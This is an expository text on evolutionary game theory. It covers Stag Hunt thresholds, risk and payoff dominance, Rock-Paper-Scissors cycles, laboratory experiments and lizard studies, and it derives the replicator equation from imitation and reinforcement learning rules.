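Let x be the share of stag hunters, with s as before. A stag hunter meets another with probability x and earns sx on average, while a hare hunter always earns 1. The replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(sx − 1).

Stag spreads if sx is greater than 1, or x is above 1/s. For s = 1.8, the threshold is 55.6 per cent. If 60 per cent of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter gets 1.08 and the share grows. At 50 per cent, a stag hunter gets 0.9 and the share shrinks, even though everyone would get 1.8 if all hunted stag and only 1 if all hunted hare.

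A larger prize lowers the threshold but never removes it. Even if s were 10, a population with fewer than 10 per cent stag hunters would lose them all. Skyrms therefore writes that "you can't" get a population from hare to stag under the replicator equation. The same is true of many other rules by which actions with higher payoffs spread, although learners that take into account their own influence on an opponent's next step can move the threshold.

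Karev gives the boundary for any Stag Hunt in terms of two payoff differences. Let A be the gain from choosing Stag instead of Hare against a stag hunter, and B the gain from choosing Hare instead of Stag against a hare hunter. Stag then spreads when the share of hare hunters is below A/(A + B).

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The threshold and the starting point are enough to predict the outcome. In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to say which equilibrium rational players would choose without any history to guide them. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the equilibrium in which everyone plays Stag is always payoff-dominant.

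Harsanyi and Selten's other test is risk dominance. A player with no idea what the other will do might treat both actions as equally likely. Stag then earns s/2 on average and Hare earns 1, so Stag is risk-dominant only if s exceeds 2. When s is 1.8, Stag is payoff-dominant but Hare is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players would see that they both prefer that equilibrium. Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance instead.

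Both players being rational is not enough to justify payoff dominance. A player who prefers the stag equilibrium still has good reason to hunt hare if he thinks the other player will, and the other may be reasoning the same way about him. Risk dominance is also open to criticism, because people usually have some evidence about each other and need not treat the two actions as equally likely.

### What rare mistakes do

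Two papers from 1993 showed that populations can also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium when players do not reason about equilibria. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which the more successful action spreads, but players occasionally change action at random. In Young's (1993) model, from *The Evolution of Conventions*, players know only part of what others did in the past. They usually choose the best reply to what they know, but sometimes make a mistake. When these random changes or mistakes are rare enough, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which in Stag Hunt is the risk-dominant one.

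This happens because one equilibrium takes more mistakes to leave than the other. Suppose 100 players all choose the best reply to the shares of Stag and Hare in the previous round, with s = 1.8. If everyone hunts hare, 56 players must switch to Stag by mistake in the same round before Stag becomes the best reply. If everyone hunts stag, 45 mistakes are enough to make Hare the best reply. When mistakes are rare, each additional mistake required makes the change many times less likely, so the population leaves Stag far more readily than Hare.

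A group of ten shows how long this takes. The group needs six simultaneous mistakes to leave Hare and five to leave Stag.

| Chance that a player makes a mistake | Average wait before Stag gives way to Hare | Average wait before Hare gives way to Stag | Long-run share of time at Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 610 rounds | about 6,800 rounds | 92% |
| 1% | about 41 million rounds | about 4.9 billion rounds | 99% |

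Rarer mistakes make the long-run prediction more precise, but it then takes much longer to come true. With 100 players and a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, a population of stag hunters would be expected to keep hunting stag for about 3 × 10⁶¹ rounds. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) shows that in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines what people do over any realistic period. Change can come much sooner if people interact only with their neighbours.

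This is a strong objection to using the long-run result to forecast what large groups will do. The objection is weaker for small groups with frequent mistakes, but there the result depends more on what the mistakes are like. If the ten players make mistakes 10 per cent of the time at Hare but only 5 per cent of the time at Stag, perhaps because they have more to lose there, they spend about 70 per cent of their time at Stag. If both rates fall far enough in the same proportion, the players again spend most of their time at Hare.

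### The one-third law

In the models of 1993, players usually choose the better action and only occasionally make mistakes. By contrast, in a 2004 model by Martin Nowak and colleagues, who reproduces, or whom others imitate, depends mostly on chance and only slightly on the game, a condition biologists call weak selection. A population that starts with one stag hunter eventually becomes all stag or all hare. Without selection, the stag hunter's descendants would take over with probability 1/N, where N is the size of the population. Selection favours Stag if it raises this probability above 1/N.

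*Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* approximates the probability as 1/N plus a correction proportional to w, the strength of selection, on condition that w times N is close to zero. The sign of the correction depends on the payoff advantage of Stag at every stage between one stag hunter and N − 1. Early stages count for more, because the descendants must get through them to reach the later ones. With k stag hunters, the weight is N − k, so that Stag is favoured if

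Σ (N − k) × (payoff to Stag − payoff to Hare) > 0,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. In a large population, these weights put the average share of stag hunters at one third. Stag therefore has to do better than Hare when a third of the population hunts stag. Its payoff at that point is s/3, so s must exceed 3. The general rule, as *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation* states it, is that selection favours a type if the balance point between the two types lies below one third.

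For small populations the exact requirement is a little stricter, s > 3(N − 1)/(N − 2), because a stag hunter cannot meet itself. For a population of ten, s must exceed 3.375.

Even when selection favours a lone stag hunter among hare hunters in this sense, the stag hunter is unlikely to take over. With N = 100, w = 0.001 and s = 4, its chance rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.02 per cent. With s = 1.8, it falls to 0.98 per cent. By the same rule, selection favours a lone hare hunter among stag hunters only if s is below 1.5, so when s is between 1.5 and 3, selection works against both newcomers. Within that range, risk dominance determines which newcomer has the better chance of taking over, and the stag hunter does if s is above 2.

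The tests differ mainly in the share of stag hunters at which they compare the two payoffs. The replicator equation uses the actual share, risk dominance uses one half, and the one-third law uses one third. The last two lines of the table therefore give different results when s is 2.5.

| | s = 1.8 | s = 2.5 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stag hunters above which Stag spreads | 56% | 40% | 25% |
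| Mistakes needed to leave Hare, out of 100 players | 56 | 41 | 26 |
| Mistakes needed to leave Stag, out of 100 players | 45 | 61 | 76 |
| Is Stag risk-dominant, and so the long-run outcome when mistakes are rare? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does weak selection favour a lone stag hunter? | No | No | Yes |

### Do larger incentives help?

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck ran an influential laboratory test in 2001, in which 192 people each played one of three Stag Hunts for 75 rounds, in groups of eight with random pairing. The threshold was 80 per cent in all three games, but how many points players lost by choosing the worse action varied. The table below shows the games when a successful stag hunt earns 45 points and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Its last two columns come from data that *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and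 Kim, 2020) collected from eight earlier experiments.

| Incentive | Hare against Hare | Hare against Stag | Advantage of Hare if half hunt stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 42 | 4.5 | 75% | 71% |
| Medium | 20 | 40 | 7.5 | 70% | 55% |
| Large | 40 | 35 | 15 | 53% | 31% |

The figures for the small incentive also include people who played the same game in a later experiment. In all three games, the average share of players choosing Stag began below 80 per cent, so Hare was on average the better reply. Players moved towards Hare faster when its advantage was larger.

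The design also made Hare safer in the large-incentive game, where it pays 35 or 40, than in the small-incentive game, where it pays 12 or 42. Dimitri Dubois, Marc Willinger and Phu Nguyen-Van separated the two effects in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*. When they raised the incentive but kept the relative riskiness of the two actions constant, people chose Stag as often as before. When they made Hare relatively safer without changing the incentive, people chose Stag much less often. Larger incentives still made players more likely to choose the best reply and more responsive to earlier rounds. The decline in stag hunting that Battalio and his colleagues found may therefore be due more to the safer Hare than to the larger incentive.

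### What predicts whether people hunt stag?

The eight experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues combined had 970 participants in 90 sessions. The earliest, by Russell Cooper and colleagues in 1992, found that people overwhelmingly chose Hare in a game where it was risk-dominant, which gave risk dominance a strong reputation. In the combined data, 96 and 100 per cent of people chose Stag by the eighth round in the two games where it was risk-dominant, but results varied widely where Hare was risk-dominant. Nine out of ten people chose Stag in one such game with a threshold of 67 per cent, though that was a single session of ten people, and nobody chose it in another with a threshold of 75 per cent.

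Most of these games had similar thresholds, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. Seventy students at Brown University played 16 Stag Hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Two stag hunters earned 90 points each and two hare hunters 60 each. Depending on the game, a lone stag hunter earned 10 to 40 points and the partner who chose Hare earned 25 to 85. At the end, the computer picked one game from one round, and the students received 35 cents for each point they had earned in it.

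Across all games, 61 per cent of choices were Stag in the first round and 51 per cent in the last, but individual games soon diverged. These seven games cover the range.

| Threshold for Stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 24% | 84% | 97% |

The size of Stag's basin of attraction, which is one minus the threshold, predicted behaviour better than risk dominance. Even so, people were less willing to hunt stag in the game with a 47 per cent threshold, where Stag was risk-dominant, than in the one with an 80 per cent threshold, where it was not. Basin size made little difference among games where Hare was risk-dominant, but a large difference among the others.

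The replicator equation predicts the direction of change fairly well. In 13 of the 16 games, Stag became more common if its first-round share was above the threshold and less common if it was below. In the other three, Stag started above the threshold but became less common. These results are averages over four sessions, which could end differently. In the game with a 43 per cent threshold, one session ended with more than 90 per cent hunting stag and another with less than 20 per cent.

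Aversion to risky amounts of money is unlikely to explain why players choose Hare too often. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in lottery tickets, so that their chance of winning a fixed prize was proportional to their points. A player who simply wants the best chance of the prize then has no reason to avoid variation in points, but behaviour was almost the same. Doubt about what the partner will do remains a plausible explanation.

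When Dal Bó and colleagues had 134 other students play just one of two games, these students chose Stag more often than those who played 16 games at once. In the game with a 62 per cent threshold, stag hunting rose to a high level over the 15 rounds, whereas it had fallen to 20 per cent among students who played all 16. The extra mental effort of having more options does not seem to explain the difference, because single games with five actions instead of two gave similar results. People may instead have carried expectations from one game to another. In the first round, they were more likely to choose Stag in a game if the neighbouring games on the screen favoured it.

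Experience with similar games can also help groups reach the better outcome. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar Stag Hunts and found that when a convention emerged, it was the payoff-dominant one, replicating a result from Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000). The payoff table determines the threshold, but people's first choices can put a group on either side of it, and those choices depend partly on the games they have played before and the other players they face.

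## Rock-Paper-Scissors: cycles without a winner

Hawk-Dove and Stag Hunt populations always settle under the replicator equation, but in Rock-Paper-Scissors no action can take over permanently. When most players choose Rock, Paper spreads, which gives Scissors an advantage, and once Scissors is common, Rock is the best reply again. The cycles may shrink until the three actions balance, or continue forever.

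### The only equilibrium

A player who always chose Rock would lose to anyone who noticed and chose Paper. Mixing only two actions does not give an equilibrium either. If everyone mixed Rock and Scissors, Rock would earn more than Scissors against both actions (0 instead of −l against Rock, and w instead of 0 against Scissors), so nobody would have a reason to keep playing Scissors. An equilibrium must therefore use all three actions, and they must earn the same, since players would otherwise drop the worst one.

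Let r, p and s be the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Their average payoffs are

Rock: ws − lp

Paper: wr − ls

Scissors: wp − lr.

Rock and Paper earn the same if w(s − r) = l(p − s). Equal earnings for the other two pairs require w(r − p) = l(s − r) and w(p − s) = l(r − p). Because w and l are positive, the differences s − r, p − s and r − p all have the same sign. But they add up to zero, so each is zero and the shares are equal.

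When all three actions are equally common, each earns (w − l)/3, so no player gains or loses by switching. Zhou (2016) points out in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* that players may therefore drift away from this balance, and that what happens next depends on how the others respond.

### Wins against losses

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of an action's share changes at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the population's average payoff. The sum of the three rates shows whether the population is moving towards the centre or away from it.

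The payoffs of the three actions add up to (w − l)(r + p + s), which is just w − l. The population average is (w − l)S, where S = rp + ps + sr, because every meeting between different actions produces one win and one loss. Subtracting the average three times gives

d ln(rps)/dt = (w − l)(1 − 3S).

S equals one third when the shares are equal and is smaller otherwise, so 1 − 3S is positive away from the centre. The product rps is largest at equal thirds and falls to zero if any action disappears. If wins are larger than losses, the product rises and the population spirals in to equal thirds. If wins and losses are equal, the product stays constant and the population follows a closed loop. If losses are larger, the product falls towards zero and the population spirals outwards. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, obtain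 the same results from a test that applies to games with any number of actions.

Suppose 50 per cent of a population plays Rock, 30 per cent Paper and 20 per cent Scissors. Then S is 0.31, and 1 − 3S is 0.07.

| | w = 2, l = 1 | w = 1, l = 1 | w = 1, l = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to Rock | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Payoff to Paper | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Payoff to Scissors | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Population average | 0.31 | 0 | −0.31 |
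| Rate of change of Rock's share | −0.105 | −0.050 | −0.045 |
| Rate of change of Paper's share | 0.147 | 0.090 | 0.123 |
| Rate of change of Scissors' share | −0.042 | −0.040 | −0.078 |
| Rate of change of ln(rps) | 0.07 | 0 | −0.07 |

Paper's share grows and the other two shrink whatever the payoffs, so the population first moves in roughly the same direction in each case. But Scissors, already the rarest action, declines almost twice as fast when losses are larger than wins as when wins are larger than losses. When wins and losses are equal, the product of the three shares stays at 0.03, and each share swings between about 18 and 52 per cent forever. A population that starts with different shares generally follows a different loop.

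Zhou explains the result by looking at ties. If a few newcomers who favour Rock join a population that plays all three actions equally often, they tie with each other more than a third of the time. Each player gets 0 from a tie and an average of (w − l)/2 from a decided round. If wins are larger than losses, the extra ties lower the newcomers' average payoff, so they do worse than everyone else and equal thirds is an ESS. If losses are larger, the extra ties raise their average payoff, and they do better than everyone else.

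Outward spirals soon bring some actions close to extinction. When nearly everyone plays Rock, Paper grows at rate w while Scissors shrinks at rate l. If w = 1, l = 2 and Paper starts this phase at 1 per cent, Scissors falls to roughly 0.01 per cent by the time Paper has taken over. Scissors then needs twice as long to recover as Paper did, and meanwhile Rock falls to about one in a hundred million. In the equation each action always comes back, but a real population would soon lose one of them. If it lost Scissors, no remaining action could beat Paper, and Paper would take over for good.

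### What an average can hide

When wins and losses are equal in size, the population's average payoff is always zero, so the logarithm of Rock's share changes at the rate w(s − p). Rock's share returns to its starting value after one full loop, so the shares of Scissors and Paper must have been equal on average over the loop. The same argument applies to the other pairs. Each action's share therefore averages exactly one third, although the population never passes through equal thirds. The averages alone are not enough to distinguish this cycle from equilibrium.

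When losses are larger, even the average does not settle. If l is twice w, each phase lasts about twice as long as the one before. At the end of a Rock phase late in the process, Rock has dominated for four-sevenths (57 per cent) of the time so far. After the Paper and Scissors phases that follow, its share has fallen to one-seventh (14 per cent), and then it climbs again. The average keeps cycling too, and each cycle takes eight times as long as the last.

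### Shapley's two learners

Deliberate learning can fail to settle, as can the imitation or reproduction that the replicator equation describes. The classic example is fictitious play, in which each player tallies the opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply to that tally. Many theorists thought such learning was the natural reason to expect Nash equilibrium, until Lloyd Shapley published a counterexample in 1964.

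In one version of Shapley's game, a win pays 2, a loss pays 1 and a tie pays nothing. Suppose that player 1 is playing Rock and player 2 Scissors. Player 2's tally fills up with Rock until Paper becomes the best reply. Player 1 is now losing, and after a while switches to Scissors. The two continue through six pairs of moves:

1. Rock against Scissors
2. Rock against Paper
3. Scissors against Paper
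4. Scissors against Rock
5. Paper against Rock
6. Paper against Scissors

The players then repeat the cycle, taking turns to win and never tying. As their tallies grow, they need more new evidence to switch moves, and with these payoffs each step eventually lasts about two and a half times as long as the one before. The only equilibrium is still for both to play each move a third of the time, but the learners move away from it unless they start in exact balance.

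A single population with the same payoffs would instead converge to equal thirds under the replicator equation. Compared with a tie, a win gains 2 and a loss gains 1, so w is 2, l is −1 and w − l is 3, which is positive. Two separate learners can avoid ties by playing different actions, but one population playing against itself can't. Buyers and sellers could also play different actions, which is why the mix in Hawk-Dove collapsed when buyers met only sellers.

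### Which cycles are stable

Larger games can contain many cycles, but learners will follow only some of them for long. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, worked out how to identify those cycles. They draw a game as a map with a point for every combination of the players' pure actions. An arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player can gain by making that switch. A cycle on this map is stable if learners who start within some region keep following it, and small disturbances do not change where they end up.

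Biggar and Papadimitriou compared the replicator equation with best-response dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play in which players always move towards the currently best action. They proved that a cycle is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other. This isn't obvious, since best-response learners switch abruptly while the replicator equation changes each action's share of the population gradually.

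The proof uses a running total of what each action would have earned. Best-response learners put all their weight on the action with the highest total. Under the replicator equation, an action's weight grows exponentially with its total, so an action whose total is far above the others gets nearly all the weight. As learners go round a stable cycle, the gaps between the totals widen, so the two rules differ only briefly, around the times when a different action takes the highest total.

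These totals can also be used to compute whether a cycle is stable. During each step of a cycle, the totals rise at constant rates until another action's total catches up with the leader's and a player switches. A matrix can turn the totals at the start of a step into those at the end, and multiplying the matrices for all the steps gives one matrix for a whole lap. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the totals eventually grow with each lap. The cycle is stable if this factor is above 1 and strictly larger in absolute value than every other eigenvalue, and if totals in the proportions given by its eigenvector take the players through the steps in the right order, with some time spent at each. In the version of Shapley's game above, the factor is about 270.

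If no arrow on the map leads off a cycle, so that the only profitable switch at each point is to the next point, the cycle is an attractor of the replicator equation whatever the exact payoffs. Shapley's six steps have this property. Cycles of four steps are a special case, because disturbances neither grow nor die away. In Matching Pennies, for example, learners circle the equilibrium on closed loops whose averages match it. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström showed in 1998 that, in two-player games whose equilibrium uses every action, averages do not converge if fictitious play follows a cycle of more than four steps.

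The eigenvalue test checks a proposed cycle but doesn't find one. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open whether any fast method can find a stable cycle in a given game, or determine that there is none. The test also doesn't cover learners whose play is chaotic or who take into account how they influence each other.

Two rules can also both produce a stable cycle but differ in how far play swings. In one population where losses are larger than wins, the replicator equation moves the shares out towards the corners. Best-response dynamics moves them to the Shapley triangle, a fixed path further in, which they then follow at a steady pace. Researchers can tell these paths apart in an experiment.

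### Stable and unstable games in the laboratory

For *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) ran eleven sessions with groups of eight students at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz. Their two main games had the following payoffs.

| | Stable game: against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors | Unstable game: against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
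|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 36 | 24 | 66 | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| **Paper** | 96 | 36 | 30 | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| **Scissors** | 24 | 96 | 36 | 0 | 72 | 60 |

In the stable game, a win scores 30 or 60 points more than a tie, and a loss scores 6 or 12 fewer. In the unstable game, a win scores 6 or 12 points more than a tie, and a loss scores 30 or 60 fewer. Because the sizes of wins and losses depend on which actions meet, the stability test compares the product of the three wins with the product of the three losses. Both games have the same equilibrium, with 25 per cent Rock, 25 per cent Paper and 50 per cent Scissors, and an average payoff of 48. A third game was also unstable, but its cycle ran in the opposite direction.

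Each student played against the average of the whole group in three-minute periods. Students chose a mixture of actions by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed how much each mixture would currently earn. In the continuous treatments they could click at any time. Their play then either changed at once or moved gradually towards the chosen mixture, taking ten seconds to get from one pure action to another. In the discrete treatments everyone made 20 choices at the same moments, from all mixtures in one treatment and from pure actions only in the other. Six groups played each tested combination of game and treatment.

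To detect cycles, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (Wang, Zhu and Xu, 2013) corrected two errors in their program, and the table uses the corrected counts. The index is the number of forward crossings minus the number of backward crossings, divided by the total and averaged over periods. An index of 1 means every crossing went in the predicted direction.

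| Treatment | Stable game: crossings per period, forward and backward | Index | Unstable game: crossings per period, forward and backward | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, slow | 9.4 and 0.8 | 0.87 | 8.2 and 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Continuous, instant | 25.2 and 5.5 | 0.65 | 31.9 and 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Discrete, mixtures | 2.3 and 1.2 | 0.38 | 2.3 and 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Discrete, pure actions | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.13 | 1.9 and 0.3 | 0.79 |

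Only the two discrete results for the stable game were statistically indistinguishable from no rotation. In the game with the reversed cycle, the index was −0.93, so the groups rotated in the opposite direction, as predicted.

The cycles were wider in the unstable game, which supports the stability test. But in continuous time they also persisted in the stable game, where theory predicted they would die out. They usually shrank over the five periods of a block, yet even in the later periods groups stayed roughly 0.1 from the equilibrium, measured as a distance between shares. Cason and colleagues think the students overshot. If a large part of a group moves towards the best reply at once, the group goes past the equilibrium and has to turn back. Their simulations of noisy learners reproduce the persistent cycles when the steps are large enough, and still give wider cycles in the unstable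 game. But they worked out this explanation after seeing the data, so the experiment doesn't test it.

Cycles in the unstable game never became as wide as the Shapley triangle or reached the corners. The replicator equation therefore predicts the direction of these students' cycles correctly but their size poorly. Best-response learning with low payoff sensitivity fits better because noise keeps the cycles small. If payoff sensitivity were low enough, play would settle even in the unstable game.

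Over the Shapley triangle, Paper's share averages 31 per cent, compared with 25 at equilibrium, and players earn 51.1 points, compared with 48. In the unstable game, Paper's observed share was between 28 and 34 per cent, depending on the treatment, and earnings were between 49.1 and 50.7. In the stable game, earnings never rose noticeably above 48. Cycling raised earnings because it led to more ties, which pay 60 in the unstable game.

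It is less clear how far the design produced the cycles. The students could almost read the best reply at each moment from the coloured triangle, and people rarely have that information. Moshe Hoffman and colleagues ran 30 sessions without continuous play. In each, eight people played everyone else in their group for 100 rounds, and the researchers reported no cycles. On average, players chose each move about a third of the time, although groups strayed further from equal thirds when a win gained only a tenth of what a loss took away.

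Wang, Zhu and Xu argued that cycles were present even in the discrete treatments of the stable game. When they counted rotations around a point near the students' average instead of the equilibrium, both indices became significant, at 0.41 and 0.14. But they found these points by searching the whole triangle, which makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. Nineteen changes of action per period are also very few for detecting a slow cycle.

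### Three hundred rounds in groups of six

A longer experiment, reported in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), gives better evidence. The researchers divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer paired the members of a group at random, and each student then saw only the two moves and the payoff from their own match. Students earned 0 for a loss, 1 for a tie and a fixed amount for a win, which differed between groups. The researchers discarded one group in which players hardly changed their actions.

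| Payoff for a win | Gain over a tie | Equal thirds under the replicator equation | Cycles per round | Rounds per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | Unstable | 0.031 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | Closed loops | 0.027 | 37 |
| 4 | 3 | Stable | 0.031 | 32 |
| 9 | 8 | Stable | 0.022 | 45 |
| 100 | 99 | Stable | 0.018 | 56 |

On average, players chose Rock 36 per cent of the time, Paper 33 per cent and Scissors 32 per cent, which is close to the equilibrium. But the groups slowly cycled from slightly too much Rock to slightly too much Paper and then Scissors. Of the 59 groups, 48 rotated in this direction overall, and rotation was somewhat faster in the second half than in the first. If players chose independently and at random, the groups would show no preferred direction.

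The payoff for a win had no statistically significant effect on the speed of the cycles. This is not evidence against the stability test, which concerns whether cycles grow or shrink in width. Chance also keeps a group of six away from the centre. Even if everyone chose at random, each action would have exactly two players in only 12 per cent of rounds. Repeated chance disturbances can keep a population rotating even if each one would die out on its own. The experiment therefore rules out independent random choice much more clearly than it rules out a stable centre.

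Wang and colleagues traced the cycles to simple habits. A player who had just won was much more likely to repeat the action than to change it. A player who had just lost tended to switch to the action that would have beaten the opponent, except when the payoff for a win was only 1.1. These habits are enough to make the group cycle. When Rock is common, Paper players mostly win and stay with Paper, while Scissors players mostly lose and many of them switch to Paper. Paper therefore becomes more common, and then Scissors does in the same way.

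The researchers measured how often players repeated or changed their action after a win, a tie and a loss, and put these frequencies into a model of a whole group. The model produced between 0.017 and 0.035 cycles per round, very close to the observed rates. A model in which players consider only their own last action, and not whether it won, produced almost no rotation. Because the frequencies came from the same games whose cycles the model reproduced, the match shows that these habits are sufficient to explain the cycles, but not that they would predict the behaviour of new players.

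Such habits can raise earnings. In the model, when a win pays a great deal, a carefully chosen set of responses earns about 10 per cent more than choosing each action at random a third of the time, because it makes ties rarer. Most sets of responses earn slightly less than random play. The students earned marginally more than the equilibrium level, although they chose each action almost exactly as often as the equilibrium requires.

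Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenmanifold in Game*, looked for rotation in six experimental treatments where people chose from a continuous range of options, such as prices or locations. They divided the range into separate actions and compared the observed rotation with the pattern that the replicator equation gives near equilibrium. The two were significantly related in every treatment. This extends the evidence for cycles well beyond games with three actions, but it does not show how wide the cycles are.

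### Orange, blue and yellow lizards

Biologists have found cyclic contests in bacteria as well as in animals. The best-known animal example is the side-blotched lizard of western North America, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males win disputes with blue males and hold large territories that overlap with those of several females. They can't watch all the females at once, so yellow males, which mimic females, can slip in and mate. Blue males guard their mates closely and so lose fewer matings to yellow males, which completes the cycle.

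Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, used field data to estimate how well each type did against the others and put the estimates into an evolutionary model. In the model, each type could invade when the one it beats was common, and the shares of the types oscillated, as they did in the wild over six years. But six years is only about one full cycle, and a single rise and fall of each type could have had other causes.

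*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* uses a much longer record, from 1990 to 2013, and three experimental populations. Earlier work had concentrated on how many offspring the males sired. The new analysis used a broader measure of fitness and confirmed that each colour beats one of the others and loses to the third, so the cyclic pattern of payoffs is fairly secure. This does not settle whether the balance between the colours is stable, since random disturbances could keep the lizards cycling around a stable centre, just as they could the students.

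Lizards also don't inherit their behaviour as simply as the replicator equation assumes. *The genetic basis of discrete and quantitative colour variation* describes the view that a single gene with three variants sets throat colour, with each lizard carrying two copies. On this view, a male with one orange copy and one blue copy behaves like an orange male. If he mates with a female that has the same two copies, a quarter of their sons will be blue, so the success of orange males also spreads the blue variant. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) have since identified the genetic basis of the three types.

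The lizard findings led researchers to look for similar games in other species with several colour types, but colour is an unreliable sign of such a game. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* reports that male European common wall lizards of different colours do not differ detectably in their social and sexual behaviour or in how they use space.

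## How individual learning rules become population equations

Players who repeat winning moves and change losing ones can keep a whole group cycling. Predicting such effects without simulating every player requires turning the individual's learning rule into an equation for the population. To derive this equation, one calculates how much a player's behaviour changes on average in one round, then makes the changes so small and frequent that chance effects cancel out.

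With two actions, A and B, let x be the share or probability of A, and let D be the payoff of A minus the payoff of B. The replicator equation is then dx/dt = x(1 − x)D.

### Copying a more successful player

Suppose each player occasionally looks at a randomly chosen member of the population and, if that person's action earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The player must see the other person's action and payoff but needs no knowledge of the game. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos set out the derivation for this rule, which they credit to Dirk Helbing, in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*.

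If A earns more, nobody switches from A to B. A share 1 − x of the players use B. Each of them sees an A-player with probability x and, having seen one, switches to A with a probability proportional to the payoff difference D. The share x therefore grows at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)D, which is the replicator equation. If B earns more, D is negative, and x shrinks according to the same equation as players switch from A to B.

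Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of strategic choices in behavioural experiments. They also point out that people usually see what others do but not what others earn. This matters for the derivation because if everyone copied a random person regardless of payoff, switches between any two strategies would cancel out on average, and only chance would change each strategy's share of the population.

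### Simple reinforcement

A player can learn without any information about others. In a rule named after the economist John Cross, payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After earning a payoff r, the player moves the probability of the action just taken a fraction αr of the way towards 1, where α is a small step size, and reduces the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1.

With two actions, the player chooses A with probability x, and x then rises by αu(1 − x) on average, where u is A's average payoff. With probability 1 − x the player chooses B, and x falls by αu′x, where u′ is B's. The average change is

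x × αu(1 − x) − (1 − x) × αu′x = αx(1 − x)(u − u′),

the replicator equation again, slowed down by the factor α.

In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2, C = 4 and payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Hawk earns 0.8 on average and Dove 0.6 when 20 per cent of opponents' moves are Hawk. A learner who plays Hawk 20 per cent of the time, with α = 0.1, raises that probability by an average of 0.064 after playing Hawk and lowers it by an average of 0.012 after playing Dove. The learner plays Dove four times as often as Hawk, so the probability of playing Hawk rises by 0.0032 per round on average.

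Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learner's path approaches the replicator solution as the steps shrink. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states this guarantee for any fixed stretch of time, but it does not extend indefinitely. Every payoff, even a poor one, strengthens the action just taken, so with a fixed step size, chance eventually leads each learner to a pure policy, which never changes again. A Hawk-Dove learner may stay near the stable mix for a long time and still end up playing only Hawk or only Dove.

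The result also depends on treating every payoff as a reward. In the working-paper version, *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Borgers and Sarin found that under other conditions a second effect, probability matching, is added to the replicator term. Suppose A is the right choice 70 per cent of the time and B the rest. The learner moves a tenth of the way towards the chosen action when it proves right, and a tenth of the way towards the other action when it proves wrong. Whichever action the learner picks, x then moves up 70 per cent of the time and down 30 per cent. It settles around 0.7, although choosing A every time would earn more.

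In these derivations, x is one player's policy. If everyone has the same policy, x is also the population's share of A. Otherwise, one has to follow the whole distribution of policies. Lahkar and Seymour (2013) derived an equation for this distribution in *Reinforcement learning in population games*.

### Q-learning and the pull towards even mixing

A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. In a one-shot game, where no later round depends on the present one, each estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the latest payoff. The player mostly picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes explores, in the simplest version by picking at random with a small fixed probability. Softmax choice, the version that gives a neat equation, makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's estimate and β is the payoff sensitivity.

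Under softmax choice, ln(x/(1 − x)) equals β times the difference between the two estimates. That difference drifts towards D, so the logarithm drifts towards βD. Converting back to x gives

dx/dt = αx(1 − x)[βD − ln(x/(1 − x))].

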